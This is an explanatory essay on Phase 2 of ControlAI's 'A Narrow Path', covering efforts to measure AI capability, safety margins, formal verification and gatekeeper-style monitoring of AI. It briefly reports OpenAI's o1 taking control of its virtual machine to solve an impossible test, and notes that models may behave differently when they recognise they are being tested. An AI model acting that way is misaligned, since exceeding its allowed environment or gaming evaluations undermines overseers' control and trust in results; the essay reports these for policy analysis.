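# Phase 2 of ControlAI's "A Narrow Path": building transformative AI under human control

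## What is Phase 2, and what must happen before it begins?

Phase 2, "Flourishing", is the last stage of *A Narrow Path*, an AI policy plan that the non-profit campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024. It covers how people could build very powerful AI for broad benefit once governments have ruled out the most dangerous kind. ControlAI works on security risks from advanced AI, mostly by briefing lawmakers and drafting policy for them. Its founder and director, Andrea Miotti, is the plan's lead author. He discussed the plan at length the month it was published in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

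The whole plan follows from the premise that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people. The summary of "A Narrow Path" says that attempts to build such AI, which it calls superintelligence, would risk human extinction. It defines superintelligence as AI more capable than humans across a general range of tasks, and possibly more capable than all humans combined. In 2024, "A Narrow Path" estimated that superintelligence could arrive in three to fifteen years. Miotti did not rely heavily on these dates, because he thought that without a plan the world would be in trouble even if it had fifteen years.

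Phase 2 aims to build transformative AI while keeping superintelligence forbidden. Transformative AI is AI that can automate much labour and speed up science while remaining a tool under human control, short of superintelligence. Miotti pictures something like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, extended to cover most of chemistry and biology.

The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti also described a tool that could automate anything people want to automate, and a system that could do this would come close to matching humans across a general range of tasks. He uses control to distinguish a tool, which empowers people, from a superintelligence, which overpowers them. Legislators can learn from this what to fear, but not where to draw the line. Miotti admits that nobody can yet draw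 it, and finding it is one of the jobs he assigns to Phase 2.

Two phases come before Phase 2. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of national laws and institutions intended to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo those laws.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

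Miotti calls the 20 years a "forcing function" because a fixed number makes policy writers ask whether their measures together would really prevent superintelligence for that long. Without one, he thinks, they drift into asking whether each measure would help a bit. He likens the exercise to working through a mathematical proof. His reasons for choosing 20 in particular are looser. Governments are slow, projects overrun, and people who know how long institutions take to build tend to tell him that 20 years may be too few.

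So the number is a test for the policies, not an estimate of how long the science in Phase 2 will take. Miotti's reasoning does not guarantee that the science will be ready when the time runs out.

Phase 0 has to meet several conditions at once. One is that no AI can break out of its environment, meaning the virtual or physical confines its developer sets. Miotti's example came from OpenAI's testing of its o1 model, which the company reported in September 2024. Testers gave the model a faulty computer-security puzzle that was impossible to solve as set. By Miotti's account, o1 gained control of the virtual machine around it, started a fresh environment and solved the puzzle there. It never left the server. He concedes that people will always argue over whether such a case counts as breaking out, so he wants outside inspectors, not the companies, to decide.

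Developers would also have to keep their systems bounded, meaning that they can show in advance which dangerous capabilities a system lacks. Miotti considers this easy for a neural network that looks for cancer in medical scans, because it was trained only on such images and isn't connected to anything that runs code. He thinks it is possible in principle for a general-purpose model, but says that nobody has done it. Read literally, the rule against unbounded AI would therefore have kept every general-purpose model of 2024 off the market until its developer found a way to comply.

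The remaining condition is licensing. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, proposes a licensing system with specific compute thresholds. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. A cloud provider or data centre that can run more than 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third type of licence, stating the application's purpose and sector.

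A data centre running at full capacity at the compute threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An operator just under the compute threshold therefore could not quickly and quietly train a model above the training threshold without pooling several sites.

But all this measures computing power, which is only a proxy for capability. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss such plans, considered this the plan's main weakness, because better algorithms get more capability from the same machines and monitoring large data centres does little to stop that. Miotti accepts that compute is a proxy, and proposes also treating an AI that outperforms human remote workers as having crossed the compute threshold. That helps, but it means Phase 0 relies on a rough measure of intelligence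 years before the phase in which scientists are supposed to develop a good one.

In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety research group, ran a hackathon to find flaws in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* keeps a copy of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T. It covers "all six policies", and the reviewer's comments place the treaty proposals it discusses in Phase 0. Giftson judged the rules on AI capabilities technically unsound and thought the treaty gave states too little reason to join. He proposed oversight that begins at the chip factory and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Even with those changes, he wrote, nobody could guarantee that the measures would last Miotti's 20 years. His critique is a single hackathon entry rather than a study.

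### The dispute over AIs improving AIs

The ban on AIs improving other AIs is the hardest condition to meet today. Miotti considers it indispensable because every other limit depends on it. If AI systems can redesign themselves or their successors at machine speed, people cannot follow what is happening, and a regulator can infer little about the new system from the bounds it set for the old one.

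A critic on LessWrong argued that the condition was not worth having because it addressed few dangers that the other conditions missed, and would be either too unpopular to enact or, once watered down, too weak to matter. ControlAI replied that the policy was narrower than it looked because it covers only "found systems", the plan's term for AI produced by mathematical optimisation, such as a trained neural network, rather than written by people. On that reading, it affects a very small share of AI activity and leaves ordinary software alone. The response to this was that the rule was still onerous, because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system run on weights found by optimisation.

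The rejoinder is right about the definition. Both sides can be right about the cost, because they are counting different things. Found systems are a very small share of all software, but they make up nearly all of what the leading AI companies sell and what their investors are paying for.

Miotti's examples show how much depends on interpretation. He would forbid using GPT-4 to help considerably with the development of GPT-5. He would allow AI to be used for transcribing a meeting about AI development or for designing chips at Nvidia. He gave no clear answer on whether an OpenAI researcher could use a language model to write code for the next model. He said this lies on a spectrum, that the danger grows as people delegate more to the machine, and that courts can settle the edge cases. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying they used their current systems to speed up their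 engineers.

By late 2026 that edge case is normal practice, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes companies as already using AI to automate their internal research, and treats this as one of the leading ways people might lose control of AI. A government that adopted Phase 0 in 2024 would have stopped this practice in its early stages. Now it would have to make the companies give up their main method of production, and Phase 2 cannot begin until some government does so.

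### When Phase 2 opens, and when the building starts

If only one country manages all this, its restraint will not last while others race ahead, because its leaders will ask why they are holding back alone. Phase 1 is meant to remove that pressure. States would agree not to let the most dangerous systems spread, and an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each member enforces the conditions. A cap on the size of any single data centre would let inspectors calculate a breakout time, the time a cheating state would need to train a forbidden model, as they do for nuclear programmes. Miotti acknowledges that states will find this hard, but he argues that the alternative is for one nuclear power to force the others to stop, which he takes to mean war.

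Phase 2 begins once safety and stability are both in place. In the summary given in "A Narrow Path", humanity then turns to "the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control". These include a science of intelligence, a theory that would predict what a system will and will not be able to do before anyone builds it; a metrology of intelligence, the scales and methods for measuring how capable a system is; and ways of engineering AI that is safe by design. Until this knowledge exists, nobody has grounds to build transformative AI and call it controlled. Phase 2 therefore starts with research, perhaps many years of it, before anyone builds transformative AI.

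The summary gives that order, but Miotti did not clearly keep to it in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. Phase 1 also includes a joint international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Miotti said GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies may do, and described it as a joint effort to build transformative AI, which member countries would receive once GUARD had proved it safe. If GUARD is doing that in Phase 1, the building starts before the science that should make it safe. Perhaps he meant that researchers would experiment behind heavy security in Phase 1 and release little until Phase 2 gave them a way to prove it safe, but he did not say so. He also listed the scientific foundations among the things the world might finish within the 20 years that Phase 0 has to cover, which puts the main work of Phase 2 inside that period.

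Others noticed that the phases are hard to carry out one at a time. The futurist David Wood chaired a webinar on the plan on 9 November 2024, with Miotti on the panel, and three days later posted the audience's unanswered questions on his blog, dw2. One person asked whether the phases were really three objectives to pursue at the same time. The questioner worried that if the world dealt with loss of control first and left the rest for later, one or two states or people might by then have concentrated power and entrenched themselves for decades.

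Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of One World Trust and had sat on the panel, wrote an answer for the post in which he called the point valid and doubted that the plan forbids overlap. He wrote that work on Phase 1 can certainly start before Phase 0 is complete, but that the first priority is to pause development towards AI of human-level generality, and longer-term stability comes after that. In reply to another question, he suggested two treaties, a quick one sufficient for Phase 0 and a more robust one for the long term.

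Whitfield did not discuss Phase 2, where the case for overlap is stronger because researchers can start on a theory of intelligence as soon as they have funding, whereas a treaty on stability needs something already in place to stabilise. Wood reached roughly this conclusion in a post on dw2 five days later, calling for the science and metrology of intelligence to be an urgent priority. He would start by pausing only superintelligence, then choose the next step based on how the research went. If it went badly, the pause would widen to all major improvements in AI. If it went well, a single global body might be allowed to work towards superintelligence, which goes further than Phase 2.

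### What ControlAI has asked for since

ControlAI has put its own effort into the earlier phases. In its March 2025 submission to the US government, it asked for an independent regulator, the three licences, and prohibitions on superintelligence, unbounded AI, breakout and AIs improving AIs. The submission does not propose a science of intelligence or a joint laboratory. The closest it comes is to mention "general intelligence benchmarks" as a trigger for regulation, and to propose a scientific group to advise the regulator and an international deal in which other countries would accept American standards and help fund research and security. It includes almost all of Phase 0, while Phase 1 appears only as that deal on American terms.

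The campaigns of 2026 are narrower still. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* aims to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and move Britain towards leading negotiations on an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban, but bills of this kind very rarely become law. In Canada, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians publicly support it, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), a retrospective by the head of the Canadian campaign. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged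 governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

None of these appeals calls for funding the science that Phase 2 depends on, even though that science is the slowest part of the plan. They keep only one element of "Flourishing", the reassurance that a ban would leave useful AI alone. The British campaign statement, quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, credits specialised AI with boosting growth, innovation and public services. This can be defended as taking the phases in order, and a ban is easier to explain to a member of parliament than a science of measuring intelligence.

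The wording of a ban could also make Phase 2 harder to reach. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would outlaw any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The bill is not ControlAI's, but it is the sort of law that Phase 0 calls for, and it might well cover a tool able to automate much of human labour.

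## Can intelligence be measured well enough to draw a safe line?

Phase 2 would begin by building a way to measure intelligence, because Miotti wants governments to limit AI the way engineers limit the load on a bridge. Engineers keep a ratio, called a safety factor, between the load that would break a structure and the load they allow on it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti reasoned that if scientists knew the level of intelligence at which an AI could overpower people, governments could apply a safety factor and forbid anything above the reduced limit. People would still get all the benefits of AI below that limit. This plan requires a scale for measuring intelligence, which does not exist.

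Miotti thinks a scale of intelligence is possible because he defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, which makes it a physical phenomenon like any other. People already rank it by intuition, placing a flower above a rock, because the flower responds a little to its surroundings, and a mouse above a flower. But they can't say whether a given model is at the level of a cat or a dog, or how many mice would match GPT-4's intelligence.

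Miotti expects the science of measuring intelligence to start as crudely as the science of measuring temperature did. People could feel that one pot of water was hotter than another long before anyone had a thermometer. He describes early investigators putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot, and writing down the difference. From there they developed scales, which let them make predictions.

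The comparison with temperature assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, but Miotti does not argue for this. Temperature turned out to be one, so thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol or air broadly agreed about which of two things was hotter. Intelligence may not be, in which case different tests could disagree about which of two AI systems is more intelligent.

### What is wrong with the existing tools

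The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked why scaling laws were not enough. These are curves, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's average error to the computing power and data used to train it. Miotti finds them useful but points out that they are observations without an underlying theory. A company can expect ten times the computing power to produce a better model, but it cannot predict when the model will program as well as a professional or start to persuade people.

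Computing power is only a proxy for intelligence, as Phase 0's critics complained, and Miotti gave two examples of how it can mislead. In 2022, Google DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that developers had been using too little data for the size of their models, and correcting this brought large gains for the same computing power. OpenAI's o1 uses extra computing power while it answers a question, which a limit on training does not count.

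Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks, have a different weakness. Developers optimise their models for them and sometimes train on the questions, so the best models soon all score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores also bunch together at the bottom, where a bad model and an extremely bad one both get zero.

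Docker said that the researcher Dan Hendrycks was preparing a much harder exam. Miotti replied that making tests harder for AIs only helps to rank them against each other. A policymaker learns little from hearing that Claude is two points ahead of ChatGPT, and would rather know whether Claude can do 80 or 90 per cent of a salesperson's job.

He would therefore extend the comparison between AIs and remote workers he proposed for Phase 0 by recording exactly where AIs fail at the same tasks and building a theory from the results. Governments would pay for much of this through their AI safety institutes, and economists would help design the studies.

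The research group Epoch AI has since tried something close to this on a small scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capabilities. This is the kind of fact Miotti wants, and no ranking of models would have revealed it. But the tasks come from one research organisation, and a regulator would learn from a pass only that a model has reached the human standard, when a safe line has to stop developers some way before the danger.

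### Do engineers need the theory first?

Docker doubted that science usually comes first. He thought inventors tinker, sell something that partly fails, improve it, and leave the grand theory for later. His example of the steam engine is a good one, because engineers had been running steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot explained, in 1824, what limits their efficiency.

Miotti agreed that people can build AI this way, since companies are doing it now, but said they cannot make it safe. When a factory explodes or a plane crashes, the survivors learn from it, but he argued that there are no retries with a technology that endangers all of humanity. He contrasted AI with the first atomic bomb, whose makers worried that it might ignite the atmosphere but understood the physics well enough to do the calculation. Even so, some later bombs were far more powerful than their designers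 expected.

His reply works for a system that could overpower everyone, but not for systems well below that level. A program that misreads cancer scans can kill patients, but hospitals can withdraw it and its developer can find the fault, much as engineers learned from exploding boilers. Miotti doesn't really deny this. He called the choice between theory and tinkering a false dichotomy, and he wants researchers to test today's systems and work up from simple problems to complex ones.

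A scan reader is clearly well below the line, even without a scale of intelligence. For a general-purpose model that can write software and act on the internet, we can't tell without such a scale, and we don't have one. So Miotti's reply is a reason for more caution as systems become more general, but a weak reason for holding back narrow ones until the theory is finished.

The bridge comparison also raises a problem that he did not discuss. Engineers know what load breaks a beam because they have broken beams, but nobody can calibrate a scale of intelligence by building an AI that overpowers humanity. Every experiment has to stay below the danger line, so locating the line requires a theory that extrapolates from their results. This strengthens Miotti's case that a theory is necessary, but it also means that nobody could check the theory directly at the point where an error would be fatal.

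### Measuring AI in hours of human work

The best-known attempt to put AIs and people on one scale comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it for a set of 228 software tasks. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks it could not get a valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. It then ran each AI several times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

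log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person, not the AI. The AI's ability determines *α*, and *β* is how steeply its success falls each time the task doubles in length. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*, which is about four minutes for GPT-4.

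METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

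METR needed the new tasks because few of the old ones were still too hard for the best models. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the old set contained only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few unsolved tasks left, METR could hardly tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

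Longer tasks restore some of that resolution, but someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. Tasks that call for judgment are even harder to score. METR included some in its November update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The second result is a problem for Phase 2 because designing evaluations is a large part of what a metrology of intelligence would require. AI is therefore speeding up the development of new models more than it is helping people measure them.

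A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

### How long would a safety factor last?

Suppose regulators drew Miotti's line by deciding that AI becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon and allowing developers to reach only a quarter of that horizon, a safety factor of 4. That margin is two doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a developer who reached the limit and carried on would use it up in about seven months.

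If everyone obeyed the limit, the margin would last indefinitely. If someone cheated, or regulators found they had set the limit in the wrong place, governments would get seven months' warning. Few could pass a new law in that time, let alone negotiate a treaty. At the older pace, they would have had about 14 months.

Measurement errors would use up part of the safety margin even if no one cheated. With a best estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a safety factor of 4 would put the danger at 48 hours, but the confidence interval extended to 66 hours. Time horizons also rise in jumps. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had more than twice that. METR's November figures are for public models, so a company could have a stronger one that it has not released.

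The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, a safety factor of 4 would shrink to about 1.7, a margin that models would cover in less than three months at the current pace. A fixed line therefore depends on the models' current level, which METR knows less precisely than their rate of improvement.

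### Why a time horizon is not a scale of intelligence

A safety factor makes sense for a bridge because every extra tonne adds the same load, but multiplying a time horizon by the same factor can take very different improvements in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AIs, they found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the pattern of the existing ones. If difficulty levels off again among longer tasks, an AI could cross a safety factor of 4 with very little improvement in ability.

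Cotra suspects that the scale may stop making sense for very long tasks. An hour of debugging can't usefully be split among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project can be divided, and a project of several years nearly always can. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep making progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. She thinks this probably won't work fully, since dividing up a big project well is itself a long task. But if it worked even fairly well, going from 80 hours to 320 would make almost no difference to what the AI could do, and regulators couldn't rely on that gap as a safety margin.

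Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In March, when the best model's official horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra thought AI agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on software tasks with extremely precise instructions, such as writing a compiler. Horizons seem to be shorter on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so the choice of tasks can shift the estimate by far more than a safety factor of 4 would cover.

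The method barely works for some kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recount that when METR applied it to video-understanding tasks, the time people took poorly predicted whether AIs succeeded. A time horizon summarizes AI progress well on software tasks with checkable answers. But overpowering people would presumably also take other abilities, such as persuasion and long-range planning, and the time horizon provides little information about those.

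### Could there be one scale at all?

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation has little metrology and produces results that nobody can compare. He proposes combining the standards of physical measurement with psychometrics, the statistics behind tests of the human mind. He acknowledges that AI, unlike length or temperature, has many attributes that only partly overlap, changes with further training, and can perform very differently depending on context. Researchers also have to infer most of what they want to know from indirect signs.

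One of the theories he draws on specifies what a scale has to do. It assigns a number to each AI so that the order of the numbers matches a real relation among the AIs, such as "is at least as capable as". Of any two numbers, one is always at least as large as the other, and numbers never rank in a circle. A single scale of intelligence is therefore possible only if AIs can be ranked in the same way. Uneven abilities can prevent that, as three imaginary systems show:

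| | Programming | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| System B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| System C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If "more capable" means scoring higher on most tasks, then B is more capable than A, C is more capable than B, and A is more capable than C. Averaging the scores avoids this circle, but it gives every system a 2, which would be little use to a regulator mainly worried about persuasion.

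People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at very different ones, which is why psychologists can speak of general intelligence. Something similar may be true of AI to some degree. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks into a single index, which covers more abilities than measuring tasks by the time they take humans, but lacks such an easily understood unit. But an AI's abilities need not keep improving together. Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated clearly on measures centred on programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Developers can widen the gaps between a model's abilities by training it intensively on tasks that a computer can mark.

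Regulators could draw a safe line without a single scale by setting a separate limit for each dangerous ability, which fits Phase 0's rule that developers must show which dangerous capabilities a system lacks. They would also have to consider combinations, because a system just under the limits for both hacking and persuasion might be more dangerous than they assumed when setting either limit. With ten abilities, there would be 45 pairs to check. Miotti's test, which compares a system with remote workers, avoids some of this problem because real jobs combine abilities, but it covers only the combinations that employers pay for.

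Even with better tests, researchers would still need a theory of intelligence. Psychologists have refined intelligence tests for more than a century without agreeing on what intelligence is. Researchers could also look for a theory by studying what happens inside the models, as interpretability researchers do, but the leading laboratories have become less ambitious about this work. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly.

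Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but this has proved difficult. It now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

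## Can a powerful AI system be proved to stay within limits?

With a scale of intelligence, governments would know where to put the limit, but developers would still have to build an AI that stays under it and show that it does before anyone switched it on. The summary of *A Narrow Path* calls this "safe-by-design AI engineering".

Developers today mostly train a model and correct its behaviour afterwards. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Docker asked why that wasn't enough, since ChatGPT seemed helpful. Miotti compared the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to using candy and a stick to raise an animal you don't understand. People reward the answers they like, but learn little about what happens inside the model or what it will do in a new setting.

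### Systems that are easy to bound

Miotti's easy case was the program that looks for cancer in scans. AlphaFold is far more powerful, but it can only output protein structures. He thinks its developer can be very confident, if not certain, that it will do nothing else. In both cases the limits come from the system's inputs and possible outputs, so nobody has to understand the network itself.

This kind of bound limits which subjects a system can work on, but not the harm it can do within them. Miotti himself says that a stronger AlphaFold covering chemistry and biology could help the wrong people create new pathogens.

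Miotti hopes that general systems can be bounded too, but concedes that this may not work for a full superintelligence. Developers would have to rule out only dangerous or illegal capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. They could do this with an interpretability method that shows the capability is missing, but no such method exists yet. They could also keep all chemistry out of the training data and show that the model had not worked it out from other material. But a user could still paste in a chapter from a chemistry textbook, and a general model could use it.

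### From a rule to a proof

Miotti would therefore use formal verification, which engineers already apply to some military helicopter and nuclear software. For example, suppose an AI controls a battery in a town that gets the rest of its electricity over one power line, which can carry up to 100 megawatts.

The developer starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and must never do. If *d* is the town's demand and *g* is the battery's output, both in megawatts, the line carries the difference. The rule "never load this line above its limit" becomes:

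*d*(*t*) − *g*(*t*) ≤ 100 at every time *t*

Next, the developer models the system and its surroundings. Suppose demand never exceeds 120 megawatts and never rises by more than 2 megawatts within a minute. The battery can supply up to 30 megawatts and responds at once. At the start of each minute the AI reads the demand and sets the battery's output for that minute.

Now suppose the AI must set *g* to at least *d* − 98, where *d* is the latest reading. During the next minute demand rises to at most *d* + 2, so the line carries at most (*d* + 2) − (*d* − 98) = 100 megawatts. The battery can always supply this much, because *d* − 98 never exceeds 22.

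This proof doesn't depend on how the AI works. The AI could be a huge neural network that nobody understands, provided that a small piece of ordinary code checks each command and replaces any that breaks the requirement. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme she directs, describes a similar arrangement with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

Finally, the developer states the assumptions behind the proof: the meter is accurate, the battery has charge, the checking code runs as written, and demand rises no faster than the model allows. If half the town turns on its air conditioning and demand jumps by 6 megawatts, the line may overload even though the proof is valid. The proof applies only to the model, and the developer can find out whether the town behaves like the model only by observing it.

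Real grids are much harder. Ammann thinks a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible, and favours certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. One kind is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is zero or less wherever the system can start, and above zero in every forbidden state. If a separate program confirms that no step can take the system from zero or less to above zero, the system can never reach a forbidden state. An AI can search for the function, and nobody has to trust the AI because the program checks its result.

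### Where the chain breaks

Now try the rule "never help anyone cause serious harm". Ammann wants specifications that can limit how much an AI raises the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. For this rule, that would give:

P(serious harm if the AI answers) − P(serious harm if it stays silent) ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is a small number that somebody has to choose. Unlike demand in the power line formula, "serious harm" can't be read from a meter. It's unclear whether the term includes a lesson in picking locks or a report that ruins a company. The specification fails first, because nobody has defined "serious harm" precisely enough to calculate with.

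Even if a parliament settled the definition, the developer would still need a mathematical model of the person asking, covering what they already know, what they could find in a library and what they will do next. Nobody has the equations for such a model, so the developer could not start the proof.

Developers can instead use a rule they can write down, such as "never output a DNA sequence on this list". A filter could provably enforce that rule, but a user might still get the sequence by asking for it in two halves. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, describes a simple function with the same problem. It should add one to a number but subtracts one, yet it is "provably correct" because its specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

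Miotti suggests starting with proofs about core components under stated assumptions, for example that the AI has a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access. He doesn't expect anyone to prove everything. HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran between 2012 and 2017, is a good precedent. It built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter by Ammann, reports that expert attackers could not break the software.

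Similar proofs about the software that confines an AI would give Phase 0's rule against breakout a much firmer basis. But they would cover only that software, and even a perfectly confined AI still talks to its users, who can act on what it tells them.

### ARIA changes course

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It is the government-funded programme most similar to this part of Phase 2. Miotti cited it as evidence that people can start working on specifications without waiting for a general theory of intelligence.

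ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a checking system like the one on the battery. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* proposed energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as the first uses. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were to work on applications. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

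In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway.

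ARIA later dropped the next funding round for physical systems too. It had hoped that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this hope had failed. By May 2026 Ammann also thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now builds tools for AI-written proofs and applies them to cybersecurity. Its eight new projects share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has not yet announced any results from them.

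ARIA changed course because it stopped expecting governments to agree on gatekeepers and companies to hold back dangerous models, not because it found that the mathematics fails. Phases 0 and 1 are supposed to secure that agreement and restraint, so the change is weaker evidence against Phase 2 than it looks. But Phase 2 has lost its best chance of an early demonstration on something like a power grid.

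### Proofs are now cheap

Miotti admitted in 2024 that formal proofs were slow and costly. The seL4 microkernel, the verified core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has quickly changed this. SoTA Letters reports that off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications.

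By September 2026 Anthropic had produced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language used to check proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own results. A regulator in Phase 2 could reasonably demand proofs that would have been far too expensive when ControlAI published the plan.

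The best test of the value of such proofs is a new version of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. Early in 2026, ten AI agents rewrote zlib in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. By itself, that theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. The new version also passed the test suite, according to slides from Lean (2026).

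A programmer then spent a weekend trying to break the program, as described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He had an AI attack the code, after removing the proofs so that the AI would not know the code was verified. The AI ran the program more than 105 million times on hostile inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had not been verified and which a 156-byte file could crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the underlying software that every proof about a Lean program assumes works correctly.

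So the proofs were correct, and the failures came from a missing specification and a false assumption. Making proofs easier to produce fixes neither problem. It may also make specifications harder to supervise, because AI can now write formal statements faster than people can read them. Last month Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, discussed the hundreds of papers that OpenAI had released in October. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), it counted 290 theorems with Lean code, including about 38 whose code does not even state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said that it did, but anyone who saw only "checked in Lean" could have believed that the computer had verified the main result.

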